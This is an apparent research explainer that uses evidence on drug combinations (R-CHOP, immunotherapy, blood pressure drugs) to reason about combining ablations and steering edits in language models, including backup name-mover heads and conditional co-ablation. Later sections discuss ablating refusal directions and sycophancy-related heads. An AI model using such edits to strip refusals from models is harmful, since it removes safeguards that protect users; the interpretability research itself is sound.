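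They first exposed a lymphoma cell line to all ten pairs for 72 hours, testing every combination of 11 doses of one drug and 11 of the other. No pair was synergistic under Bliss or Loewe. Most were close to the predictions, but cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin each made vincristine much less effective, probably because DNA damage stops cells from dividing, so fewer reach the stage at which vincristine can kill them.

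They then tested all 26 combinations of two to five drugs on three cell lines. The combination index for all five drugs together was 0.80, 1.1 and 1.7 in the three lines, ranging from slightly better than additive to clearly worse.

To look for shared resistance, the researchers randomly mutated lymphoma cells and labelled a million of them with DNA barcodes, which the cells' descendants inherit. They let the cells multiply, divided them between cultures, and treated each culture with one drug. They counted a clone (all the descendants of one labelled cell) as resistant if its barcode became at least ten times as common. They used single drugs because a clone that survives a mixture might resist all the drugs or just one of them very strongly.

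Prednisolone, the active form of prednisone, slowed the cells' growth without killing them, so the main comparison covered the other four drugs. Between 2,000 and 13,000 clones resisted each drug. Only 30 to 300 resisted both drugs in a pair, 1 to 10 resisted three, and none resisted all four.

Some overlap will occur by chance. If a share f_A of clones resists drug A and a share f_B resists drug B, chance alone gives an overlap of f_A × f_B. The largest possible overlap is the smaller of the two shares. Palmer and colleagues place the observed overlap between these limits with a score, ξ:

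observed overlap = (1 − ξ) × f_A × f_B + ξ × min(f_A, f_B)

A score of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce, and 1 means the overlap is as large as possible. The average score was 0.016, compared with 0.69 for two experiments with vincristine at different concentrations.

Researchers used genetic screens to look for single genes that could protect a cell against several drugs. When they turned genes down, they found 19 that gave resistance to two of the four drugs, four to three drugs, and none to all four. They turned genes up in a leukaemia cell line, which was easier to modify, and tested three drugs. They found 42 genes that gave resistance to two drugs and four to all three. Two of those four are involved in making glutathione, which helps cells withstand chemotherapy. The average score across the screens was 0.05.

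### Why 99% and 99% can make 99.99%

If two drugs each kill 99% of cells and their survivors overlap only by chance, 1% of 1% survive and the pair kills 99.99%. This matches the prediction of Bliss independence, 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.9801 = 0.9999, so the pair shows no synergy even though it leaves a hundredth as many cells as either drug alone.

Patients with this lymphoma often have more than 10¹⁰ cancer cells at diagnosis. Five drugs that each killed 99% of cells would leave about one cell in 10¹⁰. Palmer and colleagues estimate that each drug in R-CHOP has to kill between 99% and 99.9% of cells on average to cure a patient, if a cure means killing every cancer cell.

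The calculation is very sensitive to overlap, even when the score is close to the minimum. Raising ξ from 0 to 0.05 increases the share of cells that survive both drugs from 0.01% to about 0.06%, or about six times as many.

These experiments don't settle whether the drugs help each other in patients, because the cultures captured only one of the ways rituximab kills cells and lacked most of the immune system. The results do show how a combination can be far better than its parts without synergy, but adding more drugs doesn't always help. ProMACE-CytaBOM, a seven-drug regimen, was no better than CHOP, the four-drug combination doctors used before rituximab. Palmer and colleagues suggest that some of its drugs didn't work in many patients, that overlapping side effects forced doctors to reduce doses, or that the same cells resisted several of the drugs.

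Another reason not to rely on synergy scores is that laboratory tests usually measure synergy near the dose that has half the maximum effect. The scores therefore mostly describe the cells that are easiest to kill, but resistant cells cause most relapses. Testing two edits at moderate strength could have the same weakness, because it may reveal little about the few prompts on which the behaviour persists even after strong edits.

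### Additive benefits in patients

*Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens* (Schlachter, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked for synergy in five large trials of immunotherapy combinations for advanced urothelial cancer, which is mostly bladder cancer. It used another definition of additivity, in which the times before the cancer progresses add up. If two drugs each delay progression by five months, the pair should delay it by ten.

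They simulated patients by drawing one time from the results for each treatment, with some correlation between the two, and adding them. They subtracted about two months from each total, because a cancer that has grown by the first scan has not benefited from treatment. They then compared the predicted times with those in the trials:

| Combination | Compared with addition |
|---|---|
| Enfortumab vedotin and pembrolizumab | No significant difference |
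| Nivolumab and chemotherapy with cisplatin | No significant difference |
| Durvalumab and tremelimumab | No significant difference |
| Atezolizumab and chemotherapy | Worse |
| Pembrolizumab and chemotherapy | Worse |

None of the combinations was synergistic. The first still cut the risk of death at any given time by 53% compared with chemotherapy, because both of its drugs work well alone. Durvalumab plus tremelimumab also matched the additive prediction but did no better than chemotherapy, because one of the two drugs does little by itself.

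In the two trials with worse results than predicted, doctors could choose cisplatin or carboplatin for the chemotherapy. When Schlachter and colleagues separated the patients by drug, immunotherapy with cisplatin matched the additive prediction, but immunotherapy with carboplatin fell significantly short of it. They conclude that carboplatin weakens the benefit of immunotherapy. This seems plausible, and their prediction for each group already allowed for how well its chemotherapy worked. However, doctors chose the drug for each patient, so differences between the patients may explain some of the result.

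A non-significant difference also doesn't prove exact additivity. The data on the added drugs came mostly from patients whose earlier treatment had failed, who tend to respond less well. This would make the predictions too low and synergy easier to find, so the failure to find any is fairly convincing. The same research group had earlier analysed combinations that US regulators approved for advanced cancers between 1995 and 2020. The benefit was additive or less in 95% of them, and significantly less than additive in 27%.

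Schlachter and colleagues added times instead of multiplying the more familiar hazard ratios, because hazard ratios depend on the comparison group. A hazard ratio divides the risk of progression at any moment under one treatment by the risk under another. Suppose drug A delays progression for 10 months and drug B for 5, with a constant risk over time. If the comparison treatment delays progression for 5 months, the hazard ratios are 0.5 and 1, and multiplying them predicts 10 months for the pair. If it delays progression for 2.5 months, the ratios are 0.25 and 0.5, and the prediction is 20 months. Adding times predicts 15 months in both cases. Percentage reductions from different network experiments similarly depend on the baseline, so an experimenter should test each edit and the combination against the same unedited model.

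### A higher dose or a second drug

Trials of blood pressure drugs have compared adding a second drug with raising the dose of the first. *Combination therapy versus monotherapy in reducing blood pressure* (2009) pooled 42 trials with 10,968 participants. Thiazides, a class of diuretics, lowered systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 7.3 mm Hg more than a placebo when taken alone, and by 14.6 mm Hg more when combined with a drug from another class. Across four drug classes, the extra reduction from adding a second drug averaged 1.01 times what simple addition predicted. Doubling the dose of one drug gave about a fifth as much extra reduction as adding a second.

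*Blood pressure-lowering efficacy of antihypertensive drugs and their combinations* (2025) covered 484 trials and 104,176 participants. One drug at its standard dose lowered systolic pressure by 8.7 mm Hg, and each doubling of the dose lowered it by a further 1.5 mm Hg. Two drugs at standard doses lowered it by 14.9 mm Hg, so the extra reduction from adding a second drug was about four times that from doubling the dose of the first.

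Adding the two drugs' separate effects gives an expected fall of 17.4 mm Hg, but the observed fall was 14.9. Some of the shortfall arises because these drugs lower pressure by about 1.3 mm Hg less for every 10 mm Hg that the starting pressure is lower. If the first drug lowers pressure by 8.7 mm Hg, the second should lower it by a further 7.6, for a total of 16.3, which is within the margin of error of the observed fall.

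The same figures suggest that low doses of two drugs can work better than a high dose of one. Doubling both drugs in a pair lowered pressure by a further 2.5 mm Hg. If halving both reduces the effect by the same amount, two half doses lower pressure by 12.4 mm Hg, compared with 10.2 for a double dose of one drug. This is a rough estimate, because the dose-response slope may be different below the standard dose. *Efficacy and safety of dual combination therapy as initial tx of HTN* (2019) examined 33 trials that compared one drug at a standard dose with pairs of drugs, including pairs with both drugs below the standard dose. Pairs with higher doses lowered pressure more.

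A pair can also have fewer side effects than one of its drugs. *Adverse Effects and Treatment Discontinuation of Blood Pressure-Lowering Drugs and Combinations* (Wang, Van Der Hoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people in 716 short trials stopped treatment because of side effects. Relative to a placebo, calcium channel blockers raised the odds of stopping by 43%. Combining them with angiotensin-receptor blockers lowered the odds by 39%, but combining them with ACE inhibitors raised the odds by 46%.

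Adding a second drug helps more than raising the dose of the first here because the first drug's dose-response curve is already quite flat at the standard dose. Network edits don't always have flat curves at the strengths people use, so adding a second edit may have less of an advantage over strengthening the first.

### Two drugs on the same hormone system

The ONTARGET trial shows what can happen when two drugs have nearly the same effect. Angiotensin II is a hormone that narrows blood vessels. ACE inhibitors such as ramipril reduce its production, and angiotensin-receptor blockers such as telmisartan stop it from acting on its receptor. ACE inhibitors don't block all production of the hormone, so there was good reason to use both.

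In *Telmisartan, Ramipril, or Both in Patients at High Risk for Vascular Events* (2008), Yusuf, Teo and colleagues randomly assigned 25,620 people with vascular disease or high-risk diabetes to telmisartan, ramipril or both, and followed them for a median of 56 months. The main outcome was death from cardiovascular causes, a heart attack, a stroke or hospital admission for heart failure.

| | Ramipril | Telmisartan | Both |
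|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in systolic pressure after 6 weeks | 6.4 mm Hg | 7.4 mm Hg | 9.8 mm Hg |
| Main outcome | 16.5% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Stopped because of symptoms of low blood pressure | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Kidney impairment | 10.2% | 10.6% | 13.5% |

The pair lowered blood pressure more than either drug alone, but by much less than the 13.8 mm Hg predicted by adding their separate effects. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the trial had no placebo group and the sum therefore counts twice any fall that would have happened without treatment.

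According to Yusuf and colleagues, the lower pressure should have reduced the main outcome by 4 to 5%, but they found no significant benefit. The confidence interval includes a reduction of that size, but such a reduction would spare only about 7 or 8 people per thousand, while 33 more per thousand had kidney impairment. The researchers suggest that patients already on other effective drugs had little left to gain, or that harm from the combination cancelled out its benefit.

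Results in people with diabetic kidney disease were similar. *Blood pressure reduction and RAAS inhibition in diabetic kidney disease* reports that the combination slowed the rise of albumin in the urine, a common sign of kidney damage. But among the 3,163 ONTARGET patients with this disease, 1.4% of those on both drugs needed dialysis for acute kidney injury, compared with 0.8% of those on ramipril alone. An edit to a network could likewise reduce an intermediate measure, such as activation along a refusal direction, without making refusals rarer, so the combination needs to be tested on the behaviour itself.

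Blocking the same system twice can help. *Cardiovascular Risk Reduction with Renin-Angiotensin Aldosterone System Blockade* describes the CHARM-Added trial, in which 2,548 patients with heart failure took either the receptor blocker candesartan or a placebo in addition to an ACE inhibitor. Of those on candesartan, 38% died of cardiovascular causes or were admitted for heart failure, compared with 42% of those on the placebo. Yusuf and colleagues note that fewer than half of these patients were taking a full dose of the ACE inhibitor, whereas ONTARGET aimed for full doses of both drugs. The CHARM-Added patients were also sicker than those in ONTARGET, so dose may not fully explain why the second drug helped. For a network, this suggests that a second edit to the same chain is more likely to help when the first has only partly blocked it.

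### Choosing edits to combine

The drug evidence mostly favours combining drugs that already work alone. Smith, Houghton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons learned from 20 years of preclinical testing in pediatric cancers* that childhood cancer specialists have long chosen drugs this way. They also describe a possible exception, vorinostat, which shrank no tumours in a trial of 21 children but increases a protein that carries a radioactive drug, MIBG, into neuroblastoma cells. In a randomised trial, tumours responded in 32% of patients who received both drugs and 14% of those who received MIBG without vorinostat. The EGFR blockers used in colorectal cancer are another exception, because they do little against BRAF-mutant tumours by themselves.

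Redundant networks are a more extreme case. Neither edit works alone, so a rule that discards weak edits will discard the pair that is needed. Requiring each edit to work alone makes sense when the edits act independently, but joint tests are necessary when there is reason to suspect that one component can back up another.

The pair's effect also depends on whether the edits fail on the same prompts. Suppose each of two edits stops a behaviour on 90% of prompts. If their failures are independent, the pair should stop it on 99%, but if both fail on the same prompts, the pair may do no better than 90%. An experimenter can record the prompts on which the behaviour survives each edit and calculate ξ from the overlap. A high ξ may mean that a common pathway bypasses both edits, in which case the pair will fail too, or that the prompts activate two redundant pathways, in which case the pair may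 work very well. Testing the pair on the prompts where each edit fails alone shows which explanation is correct.

The same calculation applies to side effects. If each of two edits leaves 95% of answers coherent and the damage is independent, about 90% should remain coherent with both. A much lower figure means that the edits make each other's damage worse. The drugs in R-CHOP mostly have different side effects, so patients can take nearly full doses of all of them. But two edits that both make a model repeat itself may have to be much weaker when combined than when used alone.

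The fairest comparison for a pair of edits is the best single edit that does equal damage. Suppose a pair removes 60% of a behaviour and leaves 90% of answers coherent. If a stronger dose of one edit removes 65% with the same coherence, adding the second target has no benefit, even if the pair is synergistic under every synergy model.

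## Finding the backup components

When a first ablation removes only part of a behaviour, the editor needs to know which components produce the rest. Searching for them with the first ablation in place works better than ablating each component of the intact model in turn and ranking them by effect. In the intact model, a backup can rank no higher than a component that does nothing, because the behaviour doesn't depend on the backup until the first ablation is made.

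### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove the point with a very small example. Let q be 1 while the main pathway is working and 0 once an experimenter has removed it. Let b be the activation of a backup and n the activation of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1 in the intact model. The logit for the behaviour is

logit = q + (1 − q)b

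and n has no influence on it. In the intact model q is 1, so the logit is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and neither does ablating the irrelevant component. The slope of the logit is also zero for both, so methods that use gradients in place of ablations can't distinguish them either. Once q is 0, the logit equals b. Ablating the backup then takes the logit from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

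Geneticists call the equivalent in cells synthetic lethality, where a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but dies without both. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and researchers can delete roughly four-fifths of them one at a time without killing the cell. To find genes that back each other up, they start with a strain that already lacks one gene and delete others from it. Cancer drugs called PARP inhibitors use the same effect. They block one form of DNA repair, which kills tumour cells that have already lost another form through a BRCA mutation but spares most healthy cells.

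The proof applies to perfect backups and to scores that consider one component at a time. Real backups leave traces in the intact model. The eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues documented in GPT-2 small tend to be active on the same prompts as the three main name movers, and they attend to the correct name. Gong and colleagues could identify the backups quite well from either property, but looking for heads that attend to a name requires knowing what the backup does. When they ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model, none of the eight were in the top 20.

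### Conditional co-ablation

Their method starts from a primary set, the components that the editor already knows to support the behaviour. It then has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on some prompts and record the logits.
2. Ablate each candidate on its own and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate again and record the change from step 3.
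5. Rank the candidates by the size of the change in step 4 minus its size in step 2.

A candidate's score is how much its ablation changes the logits after the primary set is removed, minus how much it changes them before. Components that matter equally in both conditions therefore score zero. Gong and colleagues measure the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. If ablating a candidate causes a change of 0.01 before the primary set is removed and 0.09 afterwards, its score is 0.08. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't alter the output probabilities, and the measure correctly counts it as no change. Because the measure covers every token, the editor doesn't have to specify a correct answer, but a high score may reflect some change in the output other than the behaviour of interest.

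With three primary heads, a candidate can interact with each head, with each pair of heads, and with all three together, which makes seven interactions. The change in the candidate's effect is exactly the sum of these interactions. The method doesn't show which of them are responsible for the change, and those with opposite signs can cancel.

The search takes two runs over the prompts for each candidate head, plus two shared runs. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, that is 284 runs, which took 5.7 seconds on one GPU with 48 prompts. Searching the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B took six minutes. Ablating every pair of those heads would take more than 520,000 runs.

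### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by how often a randomly chosen backup came above a randomly chosen other head. Chance is 50%.

| Ranking in GPT-2 small | Score |
|---|---|
| Single ablations in the intact model | 60% |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 67% |
| Step 4 alone, without the subtraction | 76% |
| Conditional co-ablation | 94% |

Four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, and about six ranked in the top 20. Ranking by the ratio of the two sizes instead of their difference put all eight in the top 20, but the ratio becomes unstable when a candidate's effect in the intact model is close to zero.

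Any large ablation disturbs a network, so the backups might have become more important whichever heads were removed. To check this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the score fell to about 40%. Finding the backups therefore depends on removing the right components. Removing one name mover was enough for a score of 94%, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the score to 74%.

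Normalisation was another possible explanation. Freezing the normalisation factors at their original values left the backups with about 80% of their growth. The score rose to 98% because the freeze reduced the growth of other heads more than that of the backups.

The researchers also tested whether the chosen heads sustain the behaviour. With the name movers ablated, they held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the ablation. This reduced the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, by another 0.90 logits. Holding random heads in the same way reduced it by 0.27 on average, with a lot of variation. But the test is not very specific, because holding heads from a gradient ranking of the intact model reduced the margin by 1.36, and none of those heads was a documented backup.

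The backups also responded gradually. As the researchers scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the average drop from ablating a backup grew from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 logits. These steps are almost equal, as Ahmad and colleagues' account of compensation as a standing gain would predict. "Dormant" is therefore too strong a word for these heads, and partly ablating the name movers would have been enough to reveal some of the backups' growth. These figures are averages over prompts, so they could hide abrupt changes on individual prompts.

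### Eleven heads removed, half the margin left

GPT-2 small starts with a margin of 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowers it by 0.28, and removing only the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, although the effects of removing each one individually add up to only 0.67. The joint loss is also more than twice what we would expect from adding the two group effects (0.58) or from Bliss independence (0.55). This is good evidence that the two groups can substitute for each other.

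Yet a margin of 1.27 remains, so the correct name is still about 3.6 times as likely as the other, down from 13 times before the edit.

Heads outside the documented backups also compensated when the researchers removed the name movers, which had directly contributed 2.52 logits to the margin. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. So slightly more than half of the compensation among the heads came from outside the documented backups. One of these other heads is a copy-suppression head that normally lowers the margin by 1.25. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that it raised the margin by 0.27 after the name movers were removed.

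Their results also raise doubts about the documented backups. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, but ablating three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Some of the remaining heads did become more important, with one head's effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31 and another going from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt containing three different names, whereas Gong and colleagues mostly used zeros. One study also measured only the margin, while the other measured the whole output. Either way, an editor should test each supposed backup before including it in an edit.

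### A shared input may be a better target

Finding the backups and removing the behaviour are different goals. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers together with eight more heads, which they chose in several ways. The last column of the table shows KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on unrelated text moved from the original and is zero if they did not change.

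| Eight heads removed with the name movers | Correct names | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 71% | 0.09 |
| Conditional co-ablation, top eight | 78% | 0.14 |
| Conditional co-ablation, next eight | 55% | 0.86 |
| Gradient ranking of the intact model | 18% | 0.47 |

Guessing between the two names would be right 50% of the time. The method that best matched the backups left the model mostly able to do the task, while the gradient ranking, which found no backups, made the model prefer the wrong name. Gong and colleagues reasonably say that damage to task performance is a poor measure of whether a method has found the backups. But for someone who wants to remove the behaviour, that damage is the aim, and the last column shows the side effects.

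The gradient ranking tends to favour earlier layers, which may explain its effect. Four earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads, pass on information about which name is repeated, and both the name movers and their backups use it. Removing these four heads alone caused a loss of 1.31 logits, as much as removing all eleven name movers and backups. An ERK inhibitor has a similar advantage over drugs that act earlier in the MAPK pathway. An editor who has found a primary component and its backup should therefore look for something that both depend on. But a shared input may also serve other behaviours, and the experiment didn't measure how removing the S-inhibition heads affected the model on unrelated text.

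### Evidence from other tasks and models

Documented backups exist only for name completion in GPT-2 small, so tests elsewhere have to use indirect measures. Gong and colleagues tried four kinds of primary set with three prompt formats each. They compared each head's score with how much of the behaviour was lost when they stopped that head from responding. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

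They also tested eight other models on repeating a sequence of random tokens. After removing the four heads that attended most strongly to the token due to be repeated, they removed ten more. Removing heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, by an average factor of 6.7. But the average factor for a gradient ranking of the intact model was 6.9, and single ablation did better than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. Outside name completion, there is little evidence that the conditional search beats a good ordinary ranking. Running both takes little enough compute that they can be compared directly.

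Joint ablations in other networks have given very mixed results:

| Targets | A alone | B alone | Sum | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups, GPT-2 small (margin lost) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| Two rows, DNABERT-2 (rise in loss) | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 2.040 |
| Rows 227 and 749, SmolLM2 (rise in loss) | 699% | 2.2% | 701% | 773% |
| Rows 227 and 161, SmolLM2 (rise in loss) | 699% | 287% | 986% | 867% |
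| Rows 161 and 749, SmolLM2 (rise in loss) | 287% | 2.2% | 289% | 2.1% |

The closest case to synthetic lethality is in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, and involves two rows of the matrix through which one MLP layer writes to the residual stream. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, found that removing either row barely affected the model's performance, but removing both made it very poor. When they only halved the rows, the amount by which the joint effect exceeded the sum of the individual effects fell from 2.01 to 0.05. If the interaction were proportional to the product of the two doses, halving both would leave a quarter of it, or about 0.50. The measured value is a tenth of that, so a search at half strength would probably have missed the pair. This is the opposite of the gradual response in GPT-2 small, and it means a search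 for backups should include full ablation even if the final edit will be weaker.

The last line of the table shows that removing row 161 of one layer in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, nearly quadruples the loss, but removing row 749 as well brings the loss almost back to normal. Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurement with separate code and got the same values, but they don't know why this happens. Removing row 749 adds to the damage from removing row 227, so its effect depends on which other row is removed. This is another reason to test combinations directly.

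### Searches that found no backup

A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when an experimenter disables the rest of the network. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026), four models completed phrases such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. The researchers found a circuit for this distinction in each model, removed it, and ran the search again. The best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Even when they removed only the 20 most important connections, the best new circuit restored less than 6%.

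The method found no compact backup in these models. Punzo and colleagues note that it could have missed a backup spread over many connections. Removing the highest-scoring connections may also have disabled a backup, because one of them ran from the input to the first MLP layer, and any backup that relied on this layer would have lost its input too. The explanation makes little difference to an editor, because removing 20 connections was enough without a second target.

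Finding a second circuit doesn't establish that a backup exists. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the text. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

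The differences came largely from the search, which has to choose between connections that are individually dispensable. If two circuits share a core, removing it may disable both, so they are not independent pathways. An editor can find the core by repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. An editor testing a circuit also needs to disable every connection outside it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that leaving on all the outgoing connections of the chosen components could overstate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

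### Two meanings of "redundancy"

Researchers use "redundancy" for opposite experimental results. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats joint damage greater than the sum of the separate effects as the sign of redundancy. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, and *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which studies medical language models, both treat joint damage less than the sum as the sign.

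The jet study's explanation is that when one head is missing, another partly compensates. But compensation shrinks the separate effects, which pushes the joint effect above their sum, as in the toy network where either component was enough. Joint damage falls below the sum for other reasons. The components may form a chain, so that removing either one breaks it, or the score may have a floor. For example, two ablations that each remove 80% of a behaviour can't remove 160% together.

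The largest set of results in which the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects comes from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated groups of three sparse-autoencoder features, mostly related to the same biological process, and measured the effect on features in a later layer. Ablating two features produced 74% of the sum, and ablating three produced 59%. Ablating the third feature after the other two usually added almost nothing. Only 7 of 5,000 measurements exceeded the sum. Kendiukhov calls this "massive redundancy", meaning that the features carry overlapping information. These results aren't evidence that backups take over, and they give no reason to ablate all three features.

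The term "synergy" causes similar confusion. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports that, of 45 pairs of heads in the name-completion task, an induction head and an S-inhibition head had the strongest synergy, because together they do something neither does alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating such pairs does less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each head separately. Both results make sense for a chain, whose parts need each other to work, so removing a second part adds little damage.

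It is therefore better to report the numbers than the label, and to report the difference between the joint effect and the sum as well as the ratio. One ratio in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* was +0.68, the largest in the study, but only because it divided an excess of 0.12 by an expected effect of 0.18. What an editor should do depends on the joint effect and on how much of the behaviour is left:

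| Joint effect | Behaviour almost gone | Much of it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Above the sum | Use the combined edit | Keep both targets and search again |
| Near the sum | Use both if the side effects are acceptable | Add a target or raise the dose |
| Below the sum | Use the better single edit | Look for a target on another pathway |

The three name movers are an example of the bottom right cell. Intervening on all three together reduced the margin by 0.28, slightly less than the 0.30 predicted from their individual effects, but nearly all of the margin remained.

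### When to stop searching

After each round, an editor can add the best new candidates to the primary set and repeat steps 3 to 5. The results of step 2 remain valid, so later rounds cost about half as much. A reasonable rule is to stop when any of these is true:

- The behaviour has fallen to the level the editor set before starting, on prompts that played no part in the search.
- In two rounds running, the new candidates do no more than random components of the same number from the same layers.
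- Damage to other tasks has passed the limit the editor set in advance.

If the search stops because new candidates no longer beat random ones, but the behaviour remains, the components still producing it are probably numerous and individually weak, or of a type that the search left out. For example, a search of attention heads would miss a backup in an MLP layer.

Continuing past this point can make the edit worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help with the task when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is ablated, so ablating them too restores part of the margin.

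Large edits are also hard to check. In Pythia-2.8B, the group of heads to be tested in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which left too few for a matched control. And a set of components may be important for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that, for circuits made of whole components, ablating another task's circuit often damaged performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons overlapped much less, so a finer search may reduce the side effects.

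An editor who can retrain the model can first concentrate the behaviour in fewer connections, using the training described in *Circuit Condensation* (2026). In the resulting circuits of at most eight connections, removing any one connection noticeably lowered accuracy. In a typical matched circuit from the model without this training, no single removal had that large an effect. The researchers could test every subset of connections in 19 circuits with up to 13 connections. On name completion, removing the whole circuit typically cut accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to chance. However, the connections left after this training still interacted, and the results describe the retrained model, not the original.

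### Safety behaviours

Sycophancy is the only safety behaviour this evidence covers. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divides it into three modes and ablates the ten most influential heads for one of them. The joint effect on that mode was 96% of the sum of their individual effects, so these heads acted almost independently. For the other two modes, the joint effect was 127% to 148% of the sum, which might suggest backup components.

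But the study measured these effects by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two heads each shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, which is twice the sum of the separate effects even without redundancy. An excess of 27% to 48% is therefore weak evidence of backups. The rate of sycophantic answers, or the logit difference between sycophantic and honest answers, would be a better measure.

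None of these studies used conditional co-ablation on refusal, toxicity, sycophancy or evaluation awareness. For refusal, the best-known target is a direction, so the primary edit would be directional ablation rather than removing a few heads. The five steps would work the same way, but nobody has shown that they find the components that maintain refusal after that edit. The score would also have to cover the whole answer instead of its first token.

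## Steering several directions or layers at once

A search for backup components can end with the behaviour still present, because many weak contributors produce what remains. An editor can then intervene on the residual stream, since every component writes to it. They can steer more strongly at one layer, add more directions at that layer, steer the same behaviour at more layers, or limit activations at several layers. It makes sense to try these roughly in that order, because stronger steering needs no new vectors, while each added direction or layer adds another setting to tune.

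### A stronger dose at one layer

Raising the dose works until the effect levels off or the text falls apart. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, compared larger doses with more layers in Qwen3.5-27B. They gave the model snippets of web text that tend to draw toxic continuations and measured how far steering lowered the average toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1. With ordinary steering vectors, the reductions were:

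| Multiplier | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 0.209 | 0.417 |

Quadrupling the steering multiplier at one layer gave only 1.7 times the effect. Steering at several layers had a larger effect than that even at the lowest multiplier, much as adding a second blood pressure drug helped more than doubling the dose of the first. But steering at several layers also makes a larger total change, and it may have harmed fluency more, since the comparison has no fluency scores for ordinary steering.

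### More directions at one layer

A single direction can miss part of a behaviour. A model might, for example, represent flattery about someone's writing differently from agreement with their politics. An editor can ablate several directions together by removing everything in the subspace they span, which is the set of all vectors that combinations of them can produce. With the directions as the rows of a matrix V,

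P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺V

h' = h − Ph

Ph is the part of h that lies in the subspace. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that still works when some directions are combinations of others.

The middle of the formula corrects for overlap between directions. Let h be (3, 4, 5), and let the directions be (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). They span the first two coordinates, so the correct result is (0, 0, 5). Ablating the first direction and then the second gives (−1.92, 2.56, 5), because the second step pushes the activation backwards along the first direction. Looping over single-direction ablations therefore leaves part of the target in place unless the directions are at right angles.

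Concept erasure has the stricter aim of making a concept unreadable from the activations. For linear classifiers and two groups of activations, the exact condition is that the groups have the same mean. No linear classifier can then do better, under a standard loss such as log loss, than giving every example the same score, because a linear classifier's average score is the same for both groups and any spread around that average only adds to the loss. Projecting out the difference between the two means makes them equal. With more groups, such as several kinds of flattery, the editor may need to project out one direction fewer than the number of groups.

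Erasure in this sense doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will stop, because the later layers of a network are not linear. Suppose the activation along some direction is always 0 in one group, and is −1 or 1 equally often in the other. Both means are 0, so no linear classifier can separate the groups, but a later layer could do so by responding to the activation's absolute value.

### How many directions refusal needs

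*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions needed to control it reliably. Each extra direction should strengthen both addition and ablation up to that number, after which more should make little difference. An answer counts as a success only if it shows the intended change and remains coherent.

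The researchers compared two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. In safety refusal, the model declines a harmful request, such as one for text that bullies a child. General refusal need not involve harm. For example, a model instructed to refuse everything declines to explain nuclear fission.

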